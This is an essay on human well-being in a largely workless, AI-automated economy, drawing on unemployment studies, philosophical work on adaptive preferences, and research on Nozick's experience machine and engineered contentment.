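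Because income rose along with everything else, this programme cannot separate the effects of money from those of work as clearly as the Bangladesh experiment does. It does give a hint about social standing, because people still waiting for their jobs already felt better, more respected and more included than similar unemployed people in other towns. The work itself cannot have caused this, since it had not begun. But they may have been looking forward to the wage, and they may already have met new people during the eight weeks of training before the job.

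Retirement is the most common way to stop working without losing one's place in society. The economist Betsey Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, cites research in which low-income workers on average gained meaning and purpose when they retired, even though they gave up the routine and company of their jobs. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at intellectual tasks.) However, retired people have a socially accepted role that an unemployed man of forty lacks.

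In *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, the economist Ioana Marinescu cites a randomised trial of a guaranteed income in the United States, run with the research group OpenResearch, as evidence that extra income does not necessarily raise well-being in the long run. She also cites a study in which losing a job significantly raised people's risk of dying. That study is harder to interpret because people who lose a job usually also lose income and standing.

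The evidence suggests that losing a wage harms people and that replacing the wage repairs only part of the harm. The loss of routine, company and other people's respect accounts for much of the rest. It is much less clear whether work adds anything for a person who already has all of these, because jobs usually provide them together. Evidence from retired low earners suggests that some jobs reduce well-being.

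### The toilet cleaner and the boulder

The carpenter might have all of these things and still be unhappy because nobody needs his stairs. The philosopher John Danaher takes this complaint seriously in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). Marinescu picks out two of the problems Danaher describes as most closely tied to work. The severance problem is that if machines do the work, people's actions no longer affect what happens in the world, so they lose their sense of achievement. The agency problem is that people lose the chance to contribute something of value to others, or to exercise virtues such as courage and generosity, and so become recipients of action rather than agents. Danaher therefore worries about passive lives at least as much as idle ones.

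Marinescu thinks people can avoid both problems with the right attitude. Her example is Hirayama, the hero of Wim Wenders's film *Perfect Days*, who cleans public toilets in Tokyo with great care, listens to old cassettes and photographs trees. She argues that what he does is unimportant but that his life has meaning because he appreciates ordinary things and wants to be of service. She compares him with Albert Camus's Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to push a boulder up a mountain forever, and who finds contentment by embracing the task.

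Hirayama is an odd example of life without work, because he has a job and the toilets need cleaning. If a machine had already cleaned them before he arrived each morning, his care would look more like a compulsion. Sisyphus is a closer example, since his work is useless, but he is content only because he has changed his attitude to something he cannot change. Most people would admire him if he had reached that attitude through reflection. If the gods had drugged him to stop him complaining, we would call it engineered contentment, even though he would look the same from the outside.

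In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom asks what purpose people could have once nobody needs human effort. Paid work would be only the first thing people lost. The carpenter could spend his days teaching his grandson to cut a joint, but a machine might teach the boy better, and the boy would never need the skill. He might still prefer to learn from his grandfather, in which case the carpenter would have something to offer that a machine can't. But that depends on the boy still wanting it, and his wants may change too.

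### What economists expect of a rich society with less work

In the surveys that Stevenson uses, life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so doubling a poor family's income raises it roughly as much as doubling a rich family's. She finds no level of income at which the effect stops. If AI made everyone much richer, people would probably report greater satisfaction. But in a poll covering 132 countries, people in poor countries were more likely than people in rich ones to say that their lives had an important purpose or meaning. The psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener, whom she cites, found that this difference disappeared when they accounted for religion.

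Stevenson prefers the Japanese idea of *ikigai*, the thing that makes a person's life worth living, which may be a grandchild, a garden or a job. In a government survey that began in 2024, Japanese people with higher incomes reported only slightly more ikigai, while volunteering and taking part in community life were much more strongly associated with it. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to replace work with something else, but it is only a correlation, and people who already have ikigai may be more likely to volunteer.

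Stevenson's historical example is housework. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners could have given American housewives much more free time, but at first people raised their standards of cleanliness instead. In 1965 mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework, much of it to meet these higher standards. Many felt that the work no longer served a purpose, which Betty Friedan described in 1963 as "the problem that has no name". Stevenson expects something similar in offices, where AI will first raise the amount and polish of the work that employers expect and only later free any time.

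The comparison is helpful, but many of those women solved the problem by taking paid jobs. Women's participation in paid work rose from under a third to 60 per cent by the end of the century. If AI takes the jobs too, people will not have that option. Stevenson argues that societies should give more honour to people's roles as parents, neighbours, coaches and volunteers. Marinescu doubts that honour alone would be enough. Wages push people to go to work even on days when they do not feel like it, and she thinks a workless society might need a similar push towards the things that make life worth living. Otherwise, she warns, companies may use AI to hold people's attention for profit, and people may drift into whatever is easiest, as the men on Marienthal's main street did without AI.

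The economist Tyler Cowen thinks this worry is premature. *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (Cowen, 2026), a talk he gave at Google DeepMind in July 2026, predicts that people will be "drenched in meaning" for a long time because they will have to rebuild every institution around AI. He points out that Americans took about forty years to make good use of electricity. He says AI has made him busier, since each hour he spends learning to use it brings benefits later, and he expects the same for horse trainers. He thinks leisure will come eventually, but mostly at the end of life. John Maynard Keynes predicted in the 1930s that people would work fifteen hours a week, but rich countries gave them long retirements instead.

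Cowen is probably right about the timing of leisure. Stevenson also notes that work fell mainly in childhood and old age during the twentieth century. But much of Cowen's evidence about meaning comes from his diary and from ambitious people he has met, and he was speaking to researchers at an AI company. Rebuilding the world's institutions may well absorb such people, but is less likely to absorb a carpenter of fifty-five, who would enter Cowen's long retirement early, without having asked for it and perhaps without the respect that usually comes with it.

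### Where the evidence runs out

No study has followed a prosperous society in which hardly anyone works. Marienthal is the closest case, but it was desperately poor. Its relief rules also caused some of the idleness the researchers recorded, because a man who earned a little by helping a farmer could lose his relief for a long time, and his neighbours might report him. Unconditional payments would not have this effect. The village had also lost some of its liveliest people, since 60 had emigrated, 47 of them under 40. Those who remained may have been more inclined to resign themselves than an ordinary population.

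The modern studies have the opposite limitation, because everyone in them lives among people who work. A lottery winner can give up her job and keep her income and her friends' good opinion, but most of her friends will still be at work during the day. If they were free too, she might have more company, or she might find that not working no longer felt like a privilege. Some of the shame of unemployment comes from comparison with people who have jobs, and that part might fade if nobody had one. Jahoda and colleagues likewise thought that despair might set in at a higher income in places where only some people had lost their work.

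Everyone in these studies, including the retired and the refugees, grew up expecting that adults work, so the evidence doesn't cover people who have only known life without paid work. The children of Marienthal come closest to an exception. The researchers added up the cost of what schoolchildren wanted for Christmas, and the average was 36 schillings for children from the surrounding villages and 12 for those from Marienthal. Almost a third of the Marienthal children wrote about their wishes in the subjunctive, often starting with what they would have liked if their parents had not been out of work. Poverty explains much of this, and children in a rich workless society would have no reason to ask for cheaper presents. But they might scale down other ambitions in the same way, without anyone intending it, and find as adults that they wanted nothing they did not already have.

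## Sen's contented poor and desires that shrink to fit bad conditions

In 1944, after the Bengal famine, researchers in India asked widows and widowers about their health. Malnutrition and related illnesses were more common among the widows, but only 2.5% of them described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5% of the widowers. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (Begon, 2015) takes the example from the economist Amartya Sen, who used it to show how little a person's satisfaction may reveal about her condition. The women were used to going without so that their husbands and children could eat, and they had come to expect poor health.

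Sen thought this was common. In the 1980s he described beggars, landless labourers and people long out of work who learn to enjoy small comforts, because it is very hard to go on for years wanting what you have no hope of getting. He thought it a serious mistake to infer from their cheerfulness that they had lost little. The resigned families of Marienthal fit his description well.

An official who measures welfare by satisfaction and has money for only one clinic should build it for the widowers, because they complain more than the widows despite being better fed. Desire theories of well-being have the same problem, since they count a widow who wants little and gets it as doing well. They also imply that the official could raise the widowers' welfare more cheaply by persuading them to expect less, as the widows do.

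The widows may have wanted more than they had. Some may have used the word "ill" only for people who could not stand up, and others may have disliked complaining to a stranger. A doctor's examination would correct for both. But if a widow truly does not want better health, measuring her preferences more accurately will not help, because her preferences have shrunk.

The philosopher John Tasioulas (2022) raises this problem for AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*. He criticises the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom he reads as holding that the right action is whatever best fulfils human preferences. Tasioulas objects that some preferences may be adaptations to oppression, and that Russell asks what our preferences should be only in the last few pages of his book. A machine that gave the widows what they wanted would do very little for them.

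### The fox and the grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster named such desires "adaptive preferences". In *Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983), he starts from La Fontaine's version of an old fable, in which a starving fox sees ripe grapes high on a trellis. He cannot reach them, so he says they are too green and fit only for louts. La Fontaine ends by asking whether this was not better than complaining.

Elster's question is for utilitarians, who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. If somebody keeps the fox away from the grapes, a utilitarian would say the fox loses nothing, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he cannot have them, so it is hard to justify keeping him away by citing his preference.

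Wanting something out of reach hurts, and LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that on Elster's account the mind relieves this discomfort without the person noticing. The account concerns only how the preference came about, so Elster could call the fox's preference adaptive even if grapes were bad for foxes.

Elster contrasts this with "character planning", in which a person sees that he cannot have what he wants and deliberately reshapes his desires. A carpenter whose wrists become too weak to build staircases is planning his character if he takes up carving spoons and trains himself to care about the curve of a handle. If he instead declares that staircases were never worth building, he is behaving like the fox. Elster also noticed that unplanned adaptation tends to go too far. The fox may end up despising the grapes when he could have calmly gone without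 them, whereas a planner gives up only what he must.

It is hard to say exactly what separates these cases. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) rejects two answers. The first is that the planner acts consciously. Colburn points out that most preferences form unconsciously, and nobody thinks there is anything wrong with getting hungry without deciding to. The second is that the planner's desires follow his higher-order preferences, meaning his preferences about what to prefer. Against this, Colburn uses an example from Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman who grew up believing that wives should obey hates washing the dishes and wishes she did not hate it. Her wish is the higher-order preference, but it is probably the one we should distrust.

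Colburn's own answer is that the fox's preference has a covert explanation, meaning one that is correct only as long as it stays hidden from the fox. He could not go on thinking the grapes were sour if he realised he thought so only because he could not reach them. Colburn compares him with cinema-goers who want ice cream because somebody has flashed single-frame adverts for it during the film, but who believe they want it because ice cream is nice. Colburn thinks autonomy consists in deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision, and that people whose reasons must stay hidden from them are not really deciding.

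### Wanting less on purpose

People have practised wanting less for more than two thousand years, and it often seems to have done them good. Elster quotes the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm's remark that the fox would be a good Buddhist if he had not deceived himself about the grapes. A Buddhist is supposed to understand her craving and work on it, while admitting that the grapes are ripe and delicious.

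The Stoics had a similar discipline. Epictetus, who had been a slave, told his students to separate what depends on them from what does not, and to want only what does. He advised anyone fond of a jug to remember that it is a jug, so that they would not be upset when it broke. This exercise requires no false belief. It also need not make people passive, since Marcus Aurelius was a Stoic and governed the Roman Empire.

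Breakey observes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few writers are willing to dismiss adaptive preferences completely. Doing so would be odd, because everyone has to fit some desires to the facts. The Alcoholics Anonymous prayer, which Elster also quotes, asks for serenity about what one cannot change, courage to change what one can, and the wisdom to tell them apart. Telling them apart is the hardest part. A widow may think that eating last is a fact of nature when it is only her family's custom, and the people who eat before her have no particular reason to correct her.

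Adapting desires to bad conditions can still be harmful when people do it deliberately. Colburn mentions David Zimmerman's worry about people whose options have become dramatically worse and who consciously try to get rid of the desires that now make them unhappy. They are not fooling themselves, and they may be right that it will hurt less, but we would still want to know who took away their options.

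In a footnote, Colburn considers someone who has tried and failed to change his own desires and turns to an expert in covert preference change. Colburn still counts this as character planning because the man knows he decided to use the expert's methods, even though they are hidden from him. By the same reasoning, a carpenter who asked for a passion for television would be planning his character if, on reflection, he approved of the person he was trying to become.

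### What makes a preference suspect

Elster and Colburn look at a preference's history. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whose *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) responds to Elster and Sen, thinks what the preference is for matters, not its history. Most adults have given up a childhood hope of being the best opera singer or basketball player in the world, often without noticing, and she says this is often a good thing.

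Her example is a set of educational videos by SEWA, an Indian organisation of self-employed women, which showed women that they had more options than they thought. According to Begon, Nussbaum holds that we approve of the preferences the women formed because we already believe in self-respect and economic independence. If the videos had taught them to hide indoors or to expect beatings, nobody would call the change progress, however much information it involved.

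Nussbaum therefore proposes a list of central capabilities that a society owes to everyone, which are real opportunities for things such as health, bodily integrity, practical reasoning and emotional attachment. A woman's habitual preference against something on the list does not count when people decide what belongs there, but an equally habitual preference for it does. This is less paternalistic than it sounds, because people are entitled to the opportunity and don't have to use it, so a woman who is able to eat may still choose to fast.

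Nussbaum hopes that people from many cultures will agree on her list after reflection, but if somebody rejects an item, her theory allows us to disregard that preference as unreliable. Begon notes that this looks like a vicious circle, in which only those who already accept the list help decide what is on it.

Serene Khader, a political philosopher who has written about aid to poor women, uses a more modest standard. She asks whether a preference is compatible with basic flourishing, a minimum that people with very different ideas of a good life could accept. For Khader, a preference is suspect if it conflicts with that minimum and the person both formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing and would probably give it up in better ones. Her test combines Nussbaum's focus on what people prefer with Elster's focus on how they came to prefer it.

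Khader also insists that what looks like an adapted desire may be a sensible bargain. A widow who gives her food to her children may love them more than herself, or she may calculate that well-fed children will be able to support her when she is old. Either way, she goes hungry only so that her children can eat, and she would probably eat more if there were more food. Khader therefore thinks that anyone who wants to improve such a woman's life should consult her first, even if she seems to have absorbed other people's low opinion of her.

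Philosophers also disagree about more disturbing cases, such as a woman who stays with a violent husband. *Adaptive Preferences*, an experimental study of what ordinary people think about such a case, contrasts theories that treat her as irrational or lacking autonomy with theories that say acceptance can be a sound response to poor alternatives. Begon thinks people misunderstand one another because "adaptive" has two meanings. It can mean that a preference is a bad guide to the person's interests, as the fox's is, or that it is a bad guide to what the person is entitled to. The widow may have made the best choice open to her, so her preference serves her well, but it would be absurd for the state to conclude that she is owed less food than a man. In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, Begon (2020) later said that we can set a preference aside in questions of justice without calling the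 person who holds it irrational.

This distinction makes Sen's argument much less insulting. It also suits questions about work, since someone could accept that a man is happier because he stopped wanting a job and still ask whether he should have had to stop.

### Two objections

Donald Bruckner argues that many of the adaptive preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth acting on, and that the person who has them is the best judge. If someone endorses such a preference on reflection, he thinks we should normally leave them alone. In *Colburn on Covert Influences* (Bruckner, 2011), he also denies that Colburn has shown that anything is wrong with preferences that form covertly.

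Suppose a woman could not afford to leave her home town and came to love it, without realizing that the first had led to the second. A friend later points this out. She thinks about it, agrees, and still loves the town. Her love does not seem defective. Colburn could reply that the explanation of her preference has changed, because she now has reasons of her own. But in that case the original defect was rather mild, since a conversation was enough to remove it.

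Bruckner refutes the view that a preference is bad simply because it adapted. But endorsement is a weaker safeguard when the process that changed a person's preferences also changed the standards they use to reflect on them. Friedman's obedient wife would endorse her obedience, at least when she managed not to mind doing the dishes. Bruckner admits that he owes a fuller account of reflection. He thinks that some kinds of reflection are inadequate, but that requiring full information about the alternatives would be too demanding. Neither point resolves the problem of a treatment designed to produce endorsement.

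The other objection concerns disabled people. Many say they are happy and would not wish their disability away, and others often reply that they have merely got used to a misfortune. In *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes attacked this reply. According to Begon, Barnes thinks Nussbaum's approach implies it, because if disability means lacking a basic good such as bodily health, anyone who likes a disabled life must have the wrong preferences.

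Barnes's best argument is that the reply would also discredit testimony we should believe. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, illustrates this with a sceptic who tells a gay man that he only thinks he is happy being gay because his preferences have adapted. Nothing the man says could refute this, since the sceptic can treat any happiness he expresses as further evidence of adaptation. Barnes adds that majorities have a terrible record of judging the lives of women and minorities. She regards discounting what disabled people say as an injustice in itself, because it denies them the credibility that others are given about their own lives.

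Marsh agrees with much of this but thinks it supports some claims better than others. If a deaf woman says she values being deaf, he thinks we should believe her. If she says she would have been no happier with hearing, she is comparing her life with one she may never have had, and her experience gives her less authority. Hearing people who are sure they would be miserable if they were deaf have the same problem. The claim that disabled people in general are no worse off has even less support, because their testimony is mixed. Some people with brittle bones say they are happy but hate the condition. In one study Marsh cites, 58% of people with locked-in syndrome, who are almost completely paralysed, did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped, although a person could be fairly content and still refuse resuscitation.

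Begon, defending the capability approach, replies that it would not normally have to exclude disabled people's preferences, though she thinks it could justifiably set some aside when working out what people are entitled to.

Even so, Barnes is probably right that anyone who treats contentment as a symptom first needs separate evidence that the condition is bad. Sen had that evidence for the widows, who were malnourished whatever they said. A stranger's mere imagining that deafness must be dreadful doesn't count as such evidence.

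Idleness falls somewhere between these. The studies of Marienthal and of the refugees in Bangladesh are evidence that losing work, or never having any, harms many people. But most of those people still wanted jobs, so the studies are much weaker evidence about people who don't want one. Researchers have the same difficulty with education. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* draws on a project about young people who had rejected university. Some such people have given up on something they would have liked, while others just have different tastes. Professors may be bad at telling the two groups apart, and people who love their work may misjudge the idle in the same way.

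### Losing the wish does not open the door

Even if adapting to a barrier makes a person happier, it may leave him no freer. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin at first treated freedom as the absence of obstacles to what a person wants. He later rejected this view because it implied that a tyrant could free his subjects by conditioning them to stop wanting what he had forbidden. Berlin concluded that freedom depends on how many doors are open to a person, whether or not he wants to go through them.

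The lecture already compared people who train themselves to want less to a man with a wounded leg who, instead of having the wound treated, cuts off the leg and teaches himself not to miss it. Either method ends the pain. Berlin could admire Epictetus, who was a slave, for his serenity, but would not accept that it had made him free.

Philip Pettit, another political philosopher, extended the argument in 2011. Pettit argues that if a prisoner cannot free himself by coming to like his cell, he cannot free himself by charming the warder into leaving it unlocked either, because the warder can lock it again at any time. He concludes that people are not free if anyone has the power to interfere with their choices at will, even if that person is kind and never uses it.

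Berlin's step is more convincing than Pettit's. Unlike the contented prisoner, the charming one can walk out this afternoon, so a follower of Berlin could say that he is freer but that his freedom is insecure. But Berlin's view also has a gap. He accepted that some doors matter more than others, partly because of their importance in a person's plan of life, and someone who can change desires may also be able to change that plan.

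The argument also applies only where other people prevent someone from doing something. The law would still bar the refugees in Bangladesh from formal jobs even if they all lost interest in working. The carpenter's case is less clear. He has no customers, but nobody forbids him to build staircases, and Berlin distinguished being unable to do something from being prevented by other people from doing it.

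### When the carpenter no longer wants to work

For two years after his customers left, the carpenter kept his chisels sharp and answered every advertisement. Eight years on, at sixty-three, he has stopped looking and does not want a job. Nobody has treated him or tried to persuade him.

On Colburn's test, whether his preference is independent depends on how he would explain it. If he says that handmade stairs were always a waste of good timber, he is in the fox's position. But he may say, accurately, that he stopped wanting work because there was none. He knows this explanation, and knowing it does not bring the wish back, so the influence on his preference is not covert. This seems a little generous, since he never decided anything. Colburn, though, claims only that a preference must be free of covert influence to be independent, and leaves open whether that is enough.

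Nussbaum would ask what he has lost. She values economic independence, so she would probably say he should have the opportunity to work, whether or not he wants it, and be free to turn it down. Khader would look at the rest of his life. If he sees friends, eats properly and decides how to spend his days, his lack of interest in work is compatible with basic flourishing. If he hardly leaves the house, she would have reason to offer him a workshop and see whether he wanted to work again. Bruckner would ask him whether he endorsed his new preference after thinking it over, and if he did, that would normally settle the matter.

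Suppose the agency that pays his income removed the wish in a week, with a treatment it never mentioned, and he thinks he has just had enough of work. This clearly fails Colburn's test, because his explanation for his preference has nothing to do with its real cause. But if the agency had told him what it was doing and treated him against his will, nothing would be covert, and he would have had even less say. So covertness cannot be all that is wrong, and a full account of independence would also have to rule out open force.

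Nussbaum's test gives the same result as before, since he has the same preference. This is a serious weakness here, because a test based only on a preference's content gives no grounds for objecting to the agency's methods, even if the agency secretly gave people a love of work. Nussbaum could object that the treatment bypasses the practical reasoning on her list, but that objection concerns how the preference came about.

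Khader's test has a different problem. The offer of a workshop might revive a faded wish, but after a thorough treatment he would refuse even the best workshop, and his refusal would look like evidence that he had never needed one. Bruckner's test is also vulnerable, because a competent agency would make sure that he approved of the result. The more effective the treatment, the less someone applying either test could detect by talking to him afterwards.

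The argument about freedom does not depend on his answers. The treatment gave him no new options, and on Pettit's view he is less free than before even if he never wants to work again, because the agency can remove other wishes too, including a wish to complain about the agency. Tasioulas would object even to a treatment that made the man happy. He thinks well-being consists largely in taking an active part in worthwhile pursuits. His example is a government that puts a happiness drug in the water supply, so that people become happy without doing anything.

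The agency might not need a treatment. It could hold back a workshop it was able to offer, knowing that men his age usually stop wanting one after a few years, and then truthfully report that it had never interfered with his desires.

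## Nozick's experience machine and whether feeling content is enough

A hedonist could approve of everything the agency did to the carpenter, as long as the carpenter felt well for the rest of his life. For a hedonist, secret treatment harms a man only if it makes his days less pleasant sooner or later. The American philosopher Robert Nozick devised the best-known test of this view, and for decades textbooks presented his test as a refutation of hedonism.

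### The machine and three reasons to refuse it

In *The Experience Machine*, a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagines a machine that can give you any experience you want. Neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you think and feel you are writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You choose two years of experiences in advance, from a large library if you like, and then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. In the tank, you believe everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick tells readers to ignore who would service the machines, and not to be put off by a few moments of distress beforehand. He then asks whether you would plug in for life.

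Nozick expects you to refuse, and gives three reasons. First, people want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. A carpenter wants the feeling of building a staircase mainly because he wants to build one. Second, people want to be a certain sort of person, and Nozick thinks someone who has spent years in a tank could not truly be called brave, kind or witty. He calls such a person "an indeterminate blob" and plugging in "a kind of suicide". Third, the machine confines people to a world made by people, with no contact with any deeper reality. Nozick thinks this explains why people argue so fiercely about psychoactive drugs, which some see as small experience machines and others as a route to that deeper reality.

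He then imagines better machines. A "transformation machine" would turn you into whatever sort of person you want to be, and a "result machine" would produce in the world whatever results you would have produced yourself. With a result machine, the carpenter could supply the whole county with staircases without picking up a chisel. Nozick is most disturbed that all these machines live our lives for us, so his complaint applies to passive lives as well as false ones.

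Giving the carpenter a taste for television is more like using Nozick's transformation machine on him than putting him in the experience machine, because it changes him without showing him anything false. But the transformation machine turns people into what they would like to be, and the carpenter never wanted to be a devoted viewer.

### From a refusal to an argument

The argument against the view that only experience matters can be set out in steps:

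1. A life in the machine would feel better from the inside than an ordinary life.
2. If only experience made a life good for the person living it, almost everyone would therefore be better off in the machine.
3. Most people think they would be worse off in it, even when they set aside their duties to others and any doubts about whether it works.
4. The best explanation is that something besides experience is good for them.
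5. So it is probably false that only experience matters.

The argument depends mostly on the step about the best explanation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* warns against skipping this step and arguing directly from what most people value to what is valuable. Most people value wealth, but someone who doesn't care about money is not necessarily making a mistake. In 1989 Nozick wrote that contact with reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important.

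Nozick's argument challenges both hedonism and the view that well-being is contentment, since a person connected to the machine could be perfectly content.

Desire theorists usually think the experience machine is not a problem for their view, because most people want a real life and the machine would not give them one. Bramble (2016) questions this in *The Experience Machine*. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a minority of people do want to plug in, and a simple desire theory implies that doing so would be good for them.

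### People who are already connected

If people refuse the machine because they value reality, they should also want to leave it once they learn they are already inside. Felipe De Brigard tested this in a study published in 2010. He gave undergraduates a scenario in which a visitor tells them that neurophysiologists connected their brains to an experience machine by mistake, and that a computer program produced everything they have lived through so far. They can return to their real lives, or they can stay and have their memory of the conversation erased.

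According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54 per cent of students who were told nothing about their real life outside the machine chose to go back to it. So did 13 per cent of those told that they were really in a maximum-security prison and 50 per cent of those told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. The philosopher Dan Weijers (2019) notes in *There's No Place Like Home* that each group had 24 students, so the difference between 54 and 50 per cent is a single student. Ross (2022) reports in *A Response to The Experience Machine* that 59 per cent stayed in the machine in a further version run by De Brigard, in which real life was nothing like the life the students knew.

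The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes only the 13 per cent who chose to leave the machine when the alternative was a prison cell, which makes people look much more attached to the machine than they were. Still, if contact with reality mattered to people above all else, it would be odd for half of them to turn down a real life in Monaco.

De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes some of the evidence that people have this bias. Experimenters gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey and let them swap it for the other at no cost, and only about 10 per cent did. Electricity customers, some with a reliable and expensive supply and others with a cheaper and less reliable one, mostly preferred whichever they already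 had. If people treat their lives like the mugs, they will refuse Nozick's machine from outside and cling to it from inside. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, returned to the argument, adding that people may also be averse to risk and that some find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. (Users of Second Life know where they are and meet real people there, so their choice is much milder than Nozick's.)

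The philosopher Basil Smith thinks people may be rational to stay. Someone who leaves De Brigard's machine loses his family, his friends and his home, and wanting to keep them is not a bias. Smith gave a similar story to a more varied group in two countries, and 71 per cent said they would stay.

Weijers's later results support Smith to some extent. In the 2019 work, he asked 140 Americans whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine that they would find vastly more enjoyable than reality, and 42 per cent thought they should. He told another 101 that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, and 68 per cent thought they should accept. They would never meet those people again whether or not they accepted, but the machine would provide improved copies. Weijers concludes that reality matters less to us than other people do.

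That conclusion seems a little hasty, because people may simply have chosen to avoid a lonely reality with nobody they loved in it. But the students who stayed in De Brigard's machine were keeping friends who, in the story, had never existed. If they stayed for those friends, they must have valued the experience of friendship a good deal.

### Choosing for a stranger

Weijers also tried to remove as many distractions as he could from Nozick's story. For *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013), he first gave the original to 79 first-year students of marketing and philosophy, and 66 of them preferred reality. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused the machine rejected some part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. Others mentioned their responsibilities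 to other people, although in Nozick's story those people could plug in too.

In the new version, a stranger called Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in a machine without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences took place in the machine. He must now choose the machine or reality for the rest of his life, and he will not remember choosing. Students had to say what would be best for Boris, ignoring everyone else. About 55 per cent of them chose the machine.

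This is about 40 percentage points more than chose it in Nozick's version. Weijers attributes 16 of those points to revising the story, 12 to having people choose for a stranger instead of themselves, and 12 to saying the stranger had already spent half their life in the machine. Status quo bias, the bias hedonists mention most often, therefore explains less than a third of the increase.

*The experience machine and the expertise defense*, a paper by Löhr, presents evidence that philosophical training does not protect people from such influences. Of the philosophers in his study who chose reality, 46 per cent misread or resisted the story in some way, compared with 39 per cent of the non-philosophers who made the same choice.

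But Boris's choice is also flawed, because his life in the machine would be far more enjoyable. Someone could think that reality is good for him but that the extra pleasure outweighs it. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said he should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

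The survey did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist believes, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a severe mistake. It is a mistake, but Rowland also asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. Most said that reality matters in itself. A subtler problem is that if Boris will be equally happy either way, even someone who is almost sure that hedonism is true would choose reality in case it is worth having.

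Roger Crisp, himself a hedonist, similarly asks us to compare two lives that feel exactly alike, one spent writing a great novel and making scientific discoveries, the other spent in a machine. Most people think the first is better. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply that the first life also helps other people, so we may be admiring it on moral grounds without noticing that it is no better for the person who lives it. Rowland asks only what is best for Boris, which reduces this worry, though people may not find it easy to separate what is good for him from what they admire morally.

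The results suggest that most people value reality to some degree, and that about half would give it up for enough pleasure. This is a problem both for hedonists and for anyone who thinks the machine is obviously a bad choice.

### Did pleasure teach us to want reality?

The hedonist Matthew Silverstein replied to Nozick in 2000 that the wish to stay in touch with reality may come from pleasure. He argued that pleasure guides how all our desires form. A boy who makes a shelf is pleased if it holds his books and miserable if it collapses. After enough shelves, he wants to make good ones even when nobody is looking, and as a man he refuses the experience machine. On this account, his refusal is a habit that served his happiness in ordinary life, and it is not evidence that reality is good for him apart from the happiness it brings.

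If the claim is that people only ever aim at pleasure, then people who refuse the machine look like counterexamples, and Silverstein has to say that they are pursuing pleasure unconsciously. It is easier to believe the weaker claim that people's choices are influenced by how pleasant or unpleasant they find the thought of each option. People put off going to the dentist even when they know they will be glad they went, and some may refuse the machine because the thought of electrodes is unpleasant now.

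The account of the shelves may well be true without helping the hedonist much. We may learn to care about our friends because their company is pleasant, but this does not show that they matter only as a source of pleasure. Evolution presumably gave us our liking for pleasure because it helped our ancestors survive, but hedonists don't conclude that pleasure is worthless.

### The pill leaves the world alone

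In 2018 Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill, and the share of people who chose the pleasant experiences rose from 29 to 53 per cent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the pill changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world. It therefore treats the pill as a separate thought experiment, in which people choose between pleasure and feelings that suit their situation.

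That makes the pill a worse test of hedonism but a much better model of engineered contentment. The tank gives the carpenter a false world in which customers queue for his stairs. With the pill, as with soma, he still lives in the real world, where he can see that his order book is empty and feels fine about it.

Nozick's reasons for refusing the machine apply unevenly to the pill. The pill does not confine the carpenter to a world that other people made. He can still do things, though he may no longer feel much need to. Whether he is still the sort of person he wanted to be depends on what the pill does to him. He may be kinder and wittier than before if it only removes a constant ache, but if it makes him indifferent to his grandson's troubles, he has lost something even though none of his beliefs are false.

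The rise to 53 per cent suggests that many people refuse the machine because of the tank, the electrodes or the false world, and have no great objection to feeling better artificially. Almost half still refused a pill that would have left their understanding of the world intact. They may have been wary of drugs or wanted their feelings to be about their lives.

### Happiness that is informed and one's own

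Wayne Sumner, one of the critics of Nozick's argument whom Rowland answers, holds a position between hedonism and its opponents. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he argues that well-being consists in happiness, meaning satisfaction with one's life, but only if that happiness is informed and autonomous, which he calls authentic. Happiness is informed if it does not depend on ignorance or false beliefs whose correction would change the person's verdict on his life. It is autonomous if the standards by which he judges his life are his own and not the product of indoctrination or manipulation.

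The philosopher Shelly Kagan's example of a deceived businessman illustrates the first condition. The man is happy because he believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they are all pretending for their own gain. He would be devastated to find out, so Sumner would not take his happiness as a measure of how well his life is going. His happiness would count if the deception would not bother him. Sumner lets each person decide how much the truth matters, which seems more reasonable than requiring everyone to care about it equally. The autonomy condition covers Sen's widows, who may have known the facts about their health but had learned from custom to expect very little.

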